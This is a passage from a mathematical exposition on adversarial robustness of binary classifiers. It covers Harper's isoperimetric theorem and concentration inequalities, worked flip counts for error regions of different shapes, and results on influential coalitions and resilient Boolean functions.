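This is the local LYM inequality, which Przykucki and Roberts also use. Applying it r times to the partial layer of the initial segment I shows that the points within r flips of I include every layer below k + r and at least a fraction λ of layer k + r, as needed for the bound.

The simplification slightly underestimates the expansion, since the first strings of a layer share many of their ones and reach more than the fraction λ of the next layer. Take n = 20 and an error region of 10,486 strings, which is 1% of the total. The layers with up to 4 ones hold 6,196 strings, and the remaining 4,290 make up 27.7% of the 15,504 strings with 5 ones, so k = 5 and λ = 0.277. With one flip, BSize(6, 0.277) is 3.09% of all strings, while the true minimum, computed string by string in the simplicial order, is 3.35%. The true minimum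 after r flips is never more than the simplified estimate for r + 1 flips, because the initial segment then contains no string with more than k + r ones and its measure is at most BSize(k + r + 1, 0).

Diochnos and colleagues reach the same bound by a different route. They begin with an inequality that Nigmatullin published in 1967 for the internal boundary of a set, meaning those members that have at least one neighbour outside it. For a set A of measure BSize(k, λ), the internal boundary contains at least

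(1 − λ) × C(n,k−1) + λ × C(n,k)

strings. The adversary gains the strings just outside the error region, so they need the external version. Let A' be the closed neighbourhood of A. A member of A has all its neighbours in A', so it cannot be in the internal boundary of A'. Every string in that internal boundary must therefore be one that the flip added. Applying Nigmatullin's inequality to A' then shows that one flip adds at least (1 − λ) × C(n,k) + λ × C(n,k+1) strings. Adding these to the original set fills layer k and a fraction λ of layer k + 1, exactly as the LYM argument does. Diochnos and colleagues describe Nigmatullin's result as an improvement on Harper's. What it improves is convenience, because the theorem with the simplicial order already gives the exact minimum for every size.

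### Later proofs and a formal version

*Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* proves an inequality that covers the vertex and edge boundaries together. Each string has some number of flips that cross the border of the set in either direction. The inequality gives a lower bound on the average of the square root of this number over the whole cube. If the set is a ball with about half of all strings, roughly one string in √n lies on the border, and each of those has about n/2 flips that cross it. If the set is a face, every string has exactly one. The average is of the same order in both cases, and both shapes are within a constant factor of the minimum. The inequality implies approximate forms of both isoperimetric theorems for sets whose measure is not too close to 0 or 1. It does not give the constant, so deriving a figure such as 1.17√n still requires Harper's exact theorem.

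A formal version exists in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program checks every logical step. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of AI agents to translate 26 textbooks into Lean. The resulting library, Atlas, includes several theorems, derived from Harper's inequality, on how fast a set of bit strings expands.

A machine-checked guarantee depends on what those theorems assume. Rammal and colleagues require a formal proof only where the textbook gives one, and otherwise allow a statement to stand as an axiom. They also count a theorem as successfully formalised if its own proof is sound but relies on a lemma with a gap. An expansion theorem can therefore appear in the library as complete even if it relies on Harper's inequality as an unproved assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which shows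 whether it depends on anything unproved.

### Which sets come close to the minimum

The bound is a good estimate of the risk under attack only if the error region expands almost as slowly as possible.

Among sets with exactly as many strings as a Hamming ball, only balls attain the minimum expansion, which Räty (2018) describes as a well-known fact in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*. In the three-bit cube, for example, the eight balls of four strings attain the minimum, and the other 62 sets of that size all expand more.

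At other sizes there can be several best shapes. A ball of radius 1 or more with its centre removed still reaches every string that the full ball reaches, which is the minimum for a set of its size. Räty also describes two equally good sets, each the union of two balls of the same radius. If the centres are one flip apart, the union is a copy of an initial segment. If they are two flips apart, the union has the same number of strings and expands to the same size for every flip budget, but it does not fit between two consecutive balls around one centre. For example, with radius 0 in three bits, {000, 100} and {000, 110} both reach six strings within one flip.

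(Terminology varies here. Räty and some others use "Hamming ball" for any set between two consecutive balls around the same centre, and say "exact Hamming ball" for what is simply a ball in this account.)

Räty also proved that a set with the smallest possible neighbourhood after one flip has the smallest possible neighbourhood after any number of flips. The error region least favourable to an adversary who can flip one bit is therefore also least favourable to an adversary who can flip a hundred.

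Real error regions are unlikely to attain the minimum exactly, so stability theorems, which describe sets that come close to it, are more relevant. Keevash and Long proved one for sets the size of a ball of radius s. For any δ between 0 and 1, if the set's vertex boundary is at most 1 + δ/(1000n) times the ball's, then the set differs from some ball in at most δ × C(n−1,s) strings. This is no more than a fraction δ of the ball's outermost layer. They proved a similar theorem for sizes between those of two balls, where the set must be close to a member of a slightly larger family of shapes called "generalised Hamming balls".

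The condition is very strict. With 10,000 bits and δ = 1/2, the boundary may exceed the minimum by only one part in 20 million. If a region meets this condition and contains about 1% of all strings, the number of strings on which it differs from a Hamming ball is less than 3% of its size. But most error regions will have a larger boundary, so the theorem will not apply to them.

Part of the strictness is unavoidable. An example is the set of n-bit strings, with n odd, that have a majority of ones among the first n − 2 bits. Because this set ignores the last two bits, it differs from every ball by at least C(n−1,(n−1)/2) strings, about half of the largest layer. Yet Keevash and Long calculate that its boundary is only 1 + 1/n times the minimum, an excess of 0.01% for 10,001 bits. To guarantee that a set matches a ball to within a small part of one layer, the allowed excess must therefore shrink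 in proportion to 1/n, though the factor of 1,000 may be an artefact of the proof.

The boundary also does not grow steadily as a set becomes less like a ball. Keevash and Long give figures for sets of 16 five-bit strings, where the ball of radius 2 has a boundary of 10. In their benchmark sets, replacing one, two, three or four of the ball's strings raises the boundary to 12, 13, 12 and 13 respectively. The set with one replacement is the exceptional set B from the proof.

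Przykucki and Roberts allow the neighbourhood to exceed the minimum by much more, but only for far smaller sets. Their sets have C(n,k) strings, about the size of a ball of radius k, where k is at most log n/(3 log log n). If such a set has a neighbourhood close enough to the minimum, then nearly all its members lie at distance exactly k from a single string. Even with a million bits, k can only be 1, which means a set of a million strings out of 2^1,000,000. The theorem therefore covers only classifiers with error rates too small to measure, and the result of Keevash and Long is the one that applies at an error rate of 1%.

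Both stability theorems measure only the growth from the first flip. A region with many small holes may gain many strings at that flip as the holes fill, and then expand almost like a ball. A large first-step boundary therefore does not imply that the adversary needs far fewer flips.

A classifier's error region can expand nearly as slowly as the bound allows, in the strict sense of "nearly" used in these theorems, only if it is close to a ball or one of the related shapes. Any other region expands faster at the first flip. The difference may be a fraction of a percent, as when membership in the region doesn't depend on two of the bits, or a large factor, as when the errors are scattered across the cube. BSize(k + r, λ) is a valid lower bound on the risk in every case, but it can be far below the actual risk.

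## Computing how many bit flips suffice

Given an error rate μ and the share μ' of inputs that the adversary wants to reach, the bound Risk_r ≥ BSize(k + r, λ) gives a number of bit flips that suffices. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the pair (k, λ) for which BSize(k, λ) = μ. This replaces the error region with a Hamming ball of the same measure, whose outermost layer may be only partly full.
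2. Choose a number of flips r and add it to k.
3. Read off BSize(k + r, λ). No classifier with error rate μ can have a lower error-region risk at this budget.
4. Increase r until the result is at least μ'.

Any statistics package with a binomial distribution can do this. Let X be the number of ones in a uniformly random string. Then k is the smallest number for which P(X ≤ k) is greater than μ, and λ = (μ − P(X ≤ k − 1)) / P(X = k).

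The value of μ must not exceed the true error rate. If a test on 1,000 random strings finds 10 errors, the estimated rate is 1%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 0.54%, which is the safer value to use. With 10,000 bits, using 0.54% instead of 1% raises the budget for 50% risk from 117 flips to 128. A test that finds no errors gives no lower limit above zero, so no flip budget follows from it.

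### Exact counts

For n = 20 and μ = 1%, we already have k = 5 and λ = 0.277. The table compares the BSize bound with the exact minimum from Harper's theorem as the number of flips increases by one at a time.

| Flips | Layers filled completely | BSize bound | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 4 ones | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | up to 5 ones | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 2 | up to 6 ones | 7.8% | 8.8% |
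| 3 | up to 7 ones | 16.5% | 19.0% |
| 4 | up to 8 ones | 29.6% | 34.1% |
| 5 | up to 9 ones | 46.1% | 52.3% |
| 6 | up to 10 ones | 63.2% | 69.9% |

Five flips are enough to reach half of all inputs, but the BSize bound shows only that six are enough. The two methods give the same count for the larger values of n below.

For n = 10,000, the strings with at most 4,883 ones have measure 0.990%, and those with exactly 4,884 ones add 0.054%. So k = 4,884 and λ = 0.18. With 116 flips the bound is BSize(5,000, 0.18) = 49.7%, and with 117 flips it is 50.5%. Reaching 99% takes 233 flips.

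### The normal approximation

For large n we can approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one, which gives a formula simple enough to evaluate on a calculator. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean.

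The number of ones has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball of measure μ around the all-zeros string therefore ends at about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 ones, and a ball of measure μ' ends at about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ')√n/2. Since each flip moves the edge by one layer, the number of flips is the difference:

r ≈ (√n/2) × (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

Going from 1% to 50% takes (0 + 2.326)/2 = 1.163 times √n flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes twice as many, because the 99% point is as far above the mean as the 1% point is below it. Diochnos and colleagues round these constants up to 1.17 and 2.34. Their exact calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits give about the same multiples of √n.

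Solving the formula for μ' gives the guaranteed risk at any budget:

μ' ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + 2r/√n).

| Flips (n = 10,000, μ = 1%) | Risk is at least about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 150 | 75% |
| 200 | 95% |

The guaranteed risk rises slowly at first, then quickly as the edge of the ball moves into the middle layers, which contain the most inputs. A budget of 10 flips is about a twelfth of the number needed to reach half of all inputs, but it raises the guaranteed risk by less than one percentage point.

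A designer can also invert the formula to find the error rate that a robustness target requires. To keep the risk at or below 5% on 10,000 uniformly random bits, the error rate must be at most about 0.41% against 50 flips, at most 0.013% against 100 flips, and less than one in 100 million against 200 flips. These limits are necessary but not sufficient, since an error region that expands faster than a ball requires an even lower error rate.

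The normal approximation is good because each layer contains a small share of the points. The Berry–Esseen inequality limits the gap between the distribution of a sum and the normal curve. For sums of yes-or-no variables, *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) gives a constant of about 0.41. With fair bits, the gap is therefore at most about 0.41/√n, or 0.41 percentage points for 10,000 bits. The limiting constant in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (2026) is 0.399 for fair bits, which makes the limiting bound half the largest layer's share of the points. The gap exists because the number of ones increases in whole steps, while the normal curve is smooth.

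The error is as large as 0.41 points only near the middle. At the 1% tail, where an error that size would be serious, a whole layer is just 0.054% of the cube. The half-layer errors at the start and the end also shift the two edges in the same direction, so they nearly cancel when one edge is subtracted from the other. In practice, rounding the formula's result up to a whole number of flips is enough.

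### A bound for every n

The formula above is a limit for large n, so a proof that has to cover every n needs something else. Diochnos and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean. For n fair bits and any s ≥ 0, it gives

P(X ≤ n/2 − s) ≤ exp(−2s²/n),

and the same limit holds for P(X ≥ n/2 + s).

Setting the right-hand side equal to μ gives s = √(n ln(1/μ)/2), so the strings with at most n/2 − s ones have total measure at most μ. A ball with the same measure as the error region contains all of these strings, so k > n/2 − s. After ⌈s⌉ flips, the expanded ball includes every string with at most n/2 ones, which is at least half of the cube.

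To continue from one half to μ', let t = √(n ln(1/(1−μ'))/2). After t more flips, the only strings that can remain outside have more than n/2 + t ones, and by Hoeffding's inequality their measure is at most 1 − μ'. The total is

r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1−μ'))/2).

When μ = 1% and μ' = 99%, each of the two terms is 1.517√n. Diochnos and colleagues report 1.52√n flips to reach 50% and 3.04√n to reach 99%.

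For a target of exactly 50%, the first term alone is enough because it already reaches half of the cube. Setting μ' = 1/2 in the full formula would add an unnecessary 0.59√n, for a total of 2.11√n.

The Hoeffding bound holds for every n, but at an error rate of 1% it gives about 30% more flips than the normal formula. The difference shrinks as errors become rarer. At an error rate of one in a million, the normal formula gives 2.38√n flips to reach 50% and the Hoeffding bound gives 2.63√n, about 11% more.

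### When "a few flips" is a fair description

The next table gives whole numbers of flips for an error rate of 1%. The exact columns use Harper's theorem and also show each count as a share of the input.

| n | To 50%, exact | To 99%, exact | To 50%, Hoeffding | To 99%, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 10 (50%) | 7 | 14 |
| 784 | 33 (4.2%) | 66 (8.4%) | 43 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 117 (1.2%) | 233 (2.3%) | 152 | 304 |
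| 1,000,000 | 1,164 (0.12%) | 2,327 (0.23%) | 1,518 | 3,035 |

If n grows a hundredfold, the number of flips grows tenfold and their share of the input falls to a tenth. With 20 bits, five flips are few but change a quarter of the input. With a million bits, 1,164 flips change just over a thousandth of the input, but that is still a lot of edits for an adversary who has to make each one by hand. An input of 784 bits, the size of a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, is in between, with 33 changed pixels.

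The budget for 50% risk falls below 1% of the bits only when n exceeds about 13,500, and below 0.1% only when n exceeds about 1.35 million. So the bound supports the claim that a small fraction of the bits is enough when the input is long, but not that a fixed number of flips, such as ten, is enough at every length.

Some papers divide the Hamming distance by n, which makes the bound of order 1/√n, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out. On that scale, flipping 117 of 10,000 bits is a distance of 0.0117.

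### How little a lower error rate helps

Reducing the error rate increases the budget only slowly. The table gives the flips that take the risk to 50% for 10,000 bits.

| Error rate | Flips to 50% | Share of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 0.65% |
| 1% | 117 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 155 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 186 | 1.9% |
| 0.0001% | 238 | 2.4% |
| 10^−100 | about 1,060 | 11% |
| 10^−1,000 | about 3,250 | 33% |
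| 2^−10,000 (one string) | 5,000 | 50% |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds 38 flips to the budget, and reducing it further to 0.01% adds only 31 more. Doubling the budget from its value at 1% would require an error rate of about 0.00016%, which is roughly 6,100 times lower. The reduction has to be this large because doubling the number of standard deviations from the mean makes the tail of a normal distribution vastly smaller.

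The first term of the Hoeffding form grows with the square root of ln(1/μ), so doubling it requires raising μ to the fourth power. An error rate of 1% would have to fall to one in 100 million. The normal formula's figure of 0.00016% is more accurate.

The bound shows that flipping a vanishing share of the bits suffices unless the error rate μ is exponentially small in n. If μ = e^(−an) for some constant a, the first Hoeffding term equals n√(a/2), which is a fixed share of the bits. If μ falls more slowly than every such exponential, as 1/n does, the share goes to zero as n grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues state the general result that the adversary needs to change only a vanishing share of the input when the error rate is at least exp(−o(n)), where o(n) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n.

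The table's error rate of 10^−1,000 illustrates how small "exponentially small" is. There are about 2 × 10^3,010 strings of 10,000 bits, so the classifier would still be wrong on about 2 × 10^2,010 of them. Testing on random inputs would almost certainly never find one of these errors, yet half of all strings would be within about 3,250 flips of one.

The shortcuts become inaccurate in this range. *A simple wide range approximation of symmetric binomial distributions* (2016) notes that the squared term in the normal exponent is only the first term of a series, and that the later terms matter far from the centre. At an error rate of 10^−1,000, the normal formula gives about 3,390 flips, 4% too many. For a single misclassified string, the Hoeffding term gives 5,887 flips, although 5,000 are enough. Both shortcuts overestimate the number of flips needed here, so their budgets still suffice.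 To avoid these overestimates, the last three rows of the table use the binomial distribution itself.

### The average number of flips

Since average robustness equals the sum of 1 − Risk_r over all budgets r, a lower bound on the risk gives an upper bound on the average:

Rob(h, c) ≤ Σ (1 − BSize(k + r, λ)), summed over r = 0, 1, 2, …

If we ignore the partial layer, the terms of this sum are P(X ≥ k), P(X ≥ k + 1) and so on. Their total is the average number of layers between a random string and the ball, where strings inside the ball count as zero. Without that last condition, strings above and below the middle would balance out and the average would be the distance from the middle layer to the ball, about −Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2. Counting the strings inside the ball as zero instead of as negative distances adds a little. Diochnos and colleagues show that for large n the addition is at most μ√(πn/8),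 which gives

Rob(h, c) ≤ −(Φ⁻¹(μ)/2)√n + μ√(πn/8).

For μ = 1%, this is 1.163√n + 0.006√n, or just under 1.17√n. Their bound for every n is √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + μ√(n/2), which is at most 1.53√n for the same μ.

The published large-n formula has a sign error. Corollary 4.12 of the full paper omits the minus sign before Φ⁻¹(μ)/2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is negative, setting μ = 0.01 gives an average of about −1.16√n flips, which is impossible. The proof has the correct value of k but loses the minus sign in the last line. Corollary 4.7 of the conference version, by Diochnos and colleagues, has the same error. Their numerical example of 1.17√n agrees with the corrected formula.

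Diochnos and colleagues describe this result as raising the error from 1% to 100% with 1.17√n flips on average. Some inputs need more flips than the average, so a budget of 1.17√n flips per input does not guarantee 100% risk. With 10,000 bits and an error region shaped like a ball around the all-zeros string, 117 flips are enough for only about half of the inputs, and the all-ones string is 5,116 flips from the nearest error. The average stays near 117 because strings that far out are extremely rare.

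Mahloujifar and colleagues define an intermediate quantity, target-error robustness, for an adversary who wants to reach a given error rate with the fewest flips on average. The best strategy is to attack the inputs nearest to the error region and leave the rest unchanged. If the error region is a ball of measure 1%, raising the error rate to 50% takes about 0.38√n flips per input, averaged over all inputs, including the unchanged ones. With 10,000 bits that is 38 flips, about a third of the 117 that a uniform budget requires. The number of flips needed can therefore differ by a factor of three depending on whether it is a maximum or an average.

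### The same bound without Harper's theorem

The square root of n does not depend on knowing which sets expand least. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality, gives nearly the same result in a few lines. It applies to any function f of n independent variables whose value changes by at most 1 when one variable changes. If a is the mean of f, then for every t ≥ 0

P(f ≤ a − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n) and P(f ≥ a + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

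Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the nearest string in the error region E. Changing one bit of x changes f(x) by at most 1, so the inequality applies.

The distance is 0 exactly when x is in E, which has probability μ. Setting t = a in the left-hand inequality gives μ ≤ exp(−2a²/n). Solving for a,

a ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

So the mean distance to an error is at most 1.517√n when the error rate is 1%. If the mean distance were larger, the inequality would imply that fewer than 1% of the inputs are at distance zero.

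The right-hand inequality limits how many inputs are much further than average from the error region. With t = √(n ln(1/(1−μ'))/2), the bound equals 1 − μ', so at least a share μ' of inputs lie within a + t flips of the error region. The two square roots add up to the same two-term formula we obtained from Harper's theorem and Hoeffding's inequality, with the same constants. Lugosi (2004) proves this form in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, and Zhao gives both proofs in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* for the case of an adversary going from a share ε of the cube to 1 − ε.

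The proof assumes only that the variables are independent. They need not be fair bits, and each may have its own distribution and any number of possible values. For 10,000 independent features, some of them yes-or-no and others with hundreds of possible values, an error rate of 1% still puts 99% of inputs within 304 changes of an error, where one change replaces the value of one feature. In Lugosi's example, which holds for any distribution with independent variables, the inputs more than 10√n changes away from a set of probability at least one half have a total probability below e^−177. Dependent features need a separate test.

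The more general McDiarmid argument gives a weaker bound when the target is 50%. It first bounds the mean distance to the error region, but the 50% budget is the median distance, and the two can differ by an amount proportional to √n. In Zhao's example, the error region in effect covers half of the cube, so the median distance to it is zero, but the mean is about 0.2√n, or 20 flips for 10,000 bits. Guaranteeing that half of the inputs are reached therefore requires the argument's second term, which raises the budget from 1.52√n to 2.11√n.

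Mahloujifar and colleagues use another inequality for independent coordinates, due to Talagrand. Under it, expanding a set S by b changes gives a set of measure at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ(S). Setting this bound equal to μ' and solving for b gives √(n ln(1/(μ(1−μ')))). This equals the two-term formula when μ = 1 − μ', for example when going from 1% to 99%, and is slightly larger otherwise.

| Method | Inputs covered | 1% to 50% | 1% to 99% | Average |
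|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harper and normal approximation | uniform bits, large n | 1.17√n | 2.34√n | 1.17√n |
| Harper and Hoeffding | uniform bits, every n | 1.52√n | 3.04√n | 1.53√n |
| McDiarmid | independent features, every n | 2.11√n | 3.04√n | 1.52√n |
| Talagrand | independent features, every n | 2.31√n | 3.04√n | not given |

For the average number of flips, McDiarmid's inequality gives a slightly better bound than the one Diochnos and colleagues prove for all n, because it avoids their extra term in μ. Harper's theorem is needed only for the smaller constants, which reduce the number of flips by between about a quarter and a half.

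No method can improve the bound's order of magnitude for every distribution with independent features. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, state that √(n ln(1/(εδ))) changes, up to a constant factor, are enough to reach all but a fraction δ of inputs from a set of measure ε, and that this is optimal. Particular distributions can still need far fewer. If each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability only 1/10,000, a typical input contains about one 1, and two typical inputs differ in about two places. The bound of 304 changes still holds in this case but is far more than the adversary needs.

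## Checking how the shape of the error region changes the count

Harper's theorem gives flip counts for the error region that expands most slowly, and other regions of the same measure may be reachable with far fewer flips. To show how many fewer, this section compares four error regions on strings of n = 127 bits, each containing 1/128 of all strings, an error rate of about 0.8%. The length 127 is convenient because a string and its 127 neighbours make 128 strings.

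### Four error regions with the same error rate

On the 127-bit cube, a Hamming ball of measure 1/128, or 0.781%, around the all-zeros string contains all strings with at most 49 ones, which make up 0.633% of the cube, and 37% of the strings with exactly 50 ones, which make up another 0.401%. Since 127 is odd, the strings with at most 63 ones are exactly half of the cube. Thirteen flips expand the ball to include only some of the strings with exactly 63 ones, so it covers about 46% of inputs. Fourteen flips expand it to about 53%.

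Suppose the classifier errs exactly when seven particular bits are all 1. This region is a subcube of measure 2^−7 = 1/128, because the other 120 bits are free. The distance from an input to the subcube is the number of zeros among the seven bits, so seven flips are always enough to reach it. Of the 128 settings of those bits, 1 has no zeros, 7 have one, 21 have two and 35 have three. These add up to 64, so exactly half of all inputs are within three flips of the subcube. These flip counts don't depend on n. With 10,000 bits and the same error rate, reaching the error region from half of all inputs takes up to 121 flips if the region is a ball, but still at most 3 if it is a subcube.

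A Hamming code is a set of strings that engineers use to correct single-bit transmission errors. To build one, number the positions from 1 to 127 and write each number with seven binary digits. For a given string, take the numbers of the positions that hold a 1 and add them digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The string belongs to the code if the total is 0000000. All 128 totals occur equally often, so the code has measure 1/128. If a string's total is some other number s, flipping the bit at position s makes the total zero. Every string outside the code is therefore one flip away from it, and a budget of one flip raises the risk from 0.8% to 100%. (The errors 100 and 011 in the three-bit majority example are a shifted copy of the three-bit Hamming code, {000, 111}.)

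Finally, let each string be an error with probability 1/128, independently of the others. An input is more than one flip from every error only if it and its 127 neighbours are all classified correctly, which has probability (127/128)^128 = 36.6%. So about 63.4% of inputs are within one flip of an error. There are 1 + 127 + 8,001 = 8,129 strings within two flips of an input, and the probability that none of them is an error is (127/128)^8,129, or about 2 × 10^−28. About 35 billion of the cube's 2^127 strings would still be out of reach, but a randomly drawn input would almost certainly not be one of them.

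| Error region | Within 1 flip | Within 2 | Within 3 | Flips to reach half | Average flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming ball | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 14 | about 14 |
| Subcube (seven bits) | 6.3% | 22.7% | 50% | 3 | 3.5 |
| Random set | 63.4% | nearly 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.36 |
| Hamming code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.99 |

Ordinary mistakes can produce regions between these extremes. Suppose the correct label of a 10,000-bit string is 1 if at least 5,000 bits are 1, and the classifier wrongly requires 5,001. It errs only on the layer of strings with exactly 5,000 ones, which is 0.8% of the cube. Half of all inputs are within 34 flips of that layer, because an adversary can reach it from strings with more ones or fewer. This count still grows as √n, but it is less than a third of the 121 flips for the ball.

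If the classifier and the ground truth together depend on only m of the n bits, flipping the other bits cannot create or remove an error, so the bound holds with m in place of n. This applies to the subcube and to the error regions of learned conjunctions. With 400 relevant bits out of 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are within 24 flips of an error instead of 117.

### Chosen flips and random flips

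All these counts assume that the adversary chooses which bits to flip based on the input. Random flips do not raise the error rate when inputs are uniformly distributed. A uniformly random string is still uniformly random after random bit flips, so it falls in the error region with probability 1/128, regardless of the region's shape or the number of flips. A test that adds random noise to uniformly random inputs therefore only measures the ordinary error rate again.

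Random flips change predictions far less often than chosen flips do. For example, the majority function on 10,000 bits outputs 1 if more than 5,000 of them are 1. An adversary who can choose 100 bits to flip can change the output whenever the number of ones is between 4,901 and 5,100, which holds for about 95% of inputs.

Random flips mostly cancel out, so 100 of them change the number of ones by only about 8 on average. Each layer near the middle contains about 0.8% of inputs, so the output changes on roughly 8 × 0.8% = 6.4% of inputs. A formula from the 1890s gives the same figure. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) explains that two normal variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, and that for majority this is accurate to within a term of order 1/√n. Flipping 1% of the bits gives a correlation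 of 0.98 between the old and new counts, so the probability is arccos(0.98)/π, or 6.4%.

The gap between random and chosen flips can be even wider. If a classifier outputs the first bit of its input, 100 random flips change its answer on only 1% of inputs, but flipping that bit changes it on every input. Stability under random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness against an adversary.

### Positions fixed in advance

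Some adversaries control the same positions in every input, like a supplier whose sensors provide certain features. They can set those bits after seeing all the others, which they cannot change. Mathematicians call the controlled positions a coalition. In *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) trace the study of coalitions to protocols in which many players combine their random bits into one coin toss while some of them cheat.

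For majority on 10,000 bits, a coalition of 100 positions can decide the output if between 4,901 and 5,000 of the other 9,900 bits are 1. This is true for about 68% of inputs, whereas 100 flips chosen anywhere can change the output for 95%. A coalition needs about 200 positions to match the 95%, because on average half of its bits already have the target value.

For other functions the difference is very large. In a tribes function, which Ben-Or and Linial introduced, the bits form separate groups called tribes, and the output is 1 if at least one tribe consists entirely of ones. With 710 tribes of 10 bits each, a given tribe is all ones with probability 1/1,024, so the output is 0 with probability (1,023/1,024)^710, almost exactly one half. A coalition can force the output to be 1 by controlling the 10 positions in one tribe. To force the output to be 0 on 95% of inputs, it needs one position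 in all but 52 of the tribes, or 658 positions.

An adversary who picks positions separately for each input does much better. On 35% of inputs, exactly one tribe is all ones, and flipping any of its bits changes the output to 0. On another 50%, no tribe is all ones, but some tribe nearly always has just one zero, and flipping it changes the output to 1. One flip therefore changes the output on about 85% of inputs, and two flips on about 97%. Majority on the same 7,100 bits would need about 60 chosen flips to reach 85%.

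The influence of a bit is the probability that changing it changes the output. If the output is 1 on half of all strings, the influences of the n bits add up to at least 1, so at least one bit has influence 1/n or more. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem of 1988 improves this lower bound from 1/n to a constant times (log n)/n. Tribes functions show that this is the best possible bound, apart from the constant.

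The theorem can be used to build a coalition one bit at a time. Suppose the function is monotone, meaning that turning a zero into a one never changes the output from 1 to 0. Fixing the most influential bit at 1 raises the probability of the output 1 by half that bit's influence. The theorem then gives an influential bit among those that remain, and the step can be repeated. Each step raises the probability by an amount of order log n/n until it is close to 1, so a number of steps proportional to n/log n is enough. Fixing bits at 0 brings the probability of the output 0 close to 1 in the same way. The result extends to functions that are not monotone, because Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani show that every function has a monotone counterpart with the same share of ones, on which no coalition has more power than it has on the original.

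The argument also works from a starting probability of 1%, so controlling a number of positions of the same order brings nearly all inputs into an error region of that measure. Reaching an error from every input takes more positions. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2024) uses the Sauer–Shelah theorem: a set with more members than there are strings with fewer than r ones contains all 2^r patterns on some set of r positions. With 10,000 bits, strings with fewer than 4,884 ones make up 0.99% of the cube. An error region of 1% therefore contains every pattern on some set of 4,884 positions, and an adversary who controls the other 5,116 can reach an error from any input. The paper also constructs functions for which an adversary who controls noticeably fewer than n/2 positions, whichever they are, fails on at least a share n^−C of inputs, for some constant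 C. This disproved Benny Chor's 1989 conjecture that the share of failures could always be made exponentially small.

Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that some functions output 0 and 1 about equally often and resist coalitions almost as large as n/log n. No coalition of fewer than a constant times n/(log n)² positions can change either probability by more than a small amount. *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) describes the design, which divides the same bits into tribes in u different ways, where u is large, and outputs 1 only if every division contains a tribe of all ones. A coalition that holds one tribe can control an ordinary tribes function, but here it settles only one of the u divisions.

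A rough calculation shows where n/(log n)² comes from. Let each tribe have w bits, and choose the sizes so that a given division has no all-ones tribe with probability about 0.69/u. Then all u divisions have one about half of the time. A coalition of q positions can decide the output only if some division depends on it. For that to happen, none of the tribes without a coalition member may be all ones, which has probability about 0.69/u. In addition, some tribe with a coalition member must have ones in all its other positions, which has probability about 2q/2^w if the members are in different tribes. Multiplying these and adding over the u divisions gives about 1.4q/2^w, which stays small until q is comparable to 2^w. Since the n bits form a number of tribes of order 2^w × log n, each with about log n bits, 2^w is of order n/(log n)². (The full proof must also deal with coalition members who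 share a tribe.)

This resistance disappears when the adversary can choose positions for each input. When the output is 0, usually only one or two divisions lack an all-ones tribe, and a single flip in each can create one. When the output is 1, some division usually has exactly one all-ones tribe, and a single flip breaks it. More generally, 1.17√n chosen flips are enough for nearly all inputs of any evenly split function, which is far fewer than n/(log n)² when n is large.

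Ajtai and Linial's proof used random choices and did not provide an efficiently computable function. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) supplied one, and Ivanov and Viola later simplified the construction. It is still an open problem whether any function can resist coalitions larger than order n/(log n)².

Features with more than two values behave differently. In an example that Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani discuss, each of n features takes one of n values with equal probability, and the output is 1 if no feature is 0, which happens on about 37% of inputs. One feature can force the output to be 0, but a small coalition can do little to force it to be 1, since every feature outside the coalition must also avoid 0. If the error region is the set of inputs with output 1, a small coalition is therefore nearly useless to the adversary. But an adversary who can choose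 which features to change for each input can cause an error on 74% of inputs with at most one change and on 92% with at most two, because an input contains only one 0 on average.

Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this with a coalition of order n/√(log n), however many values each coordinate can take. In *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]^n via the Junta Theorem* (2026), Friedgut then reduced the coalition size to order n/log n with a shorter proof. ChatGPT-6 Astra found the proof after he suggested which tools to use.

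### An explanation that does not rely on measure

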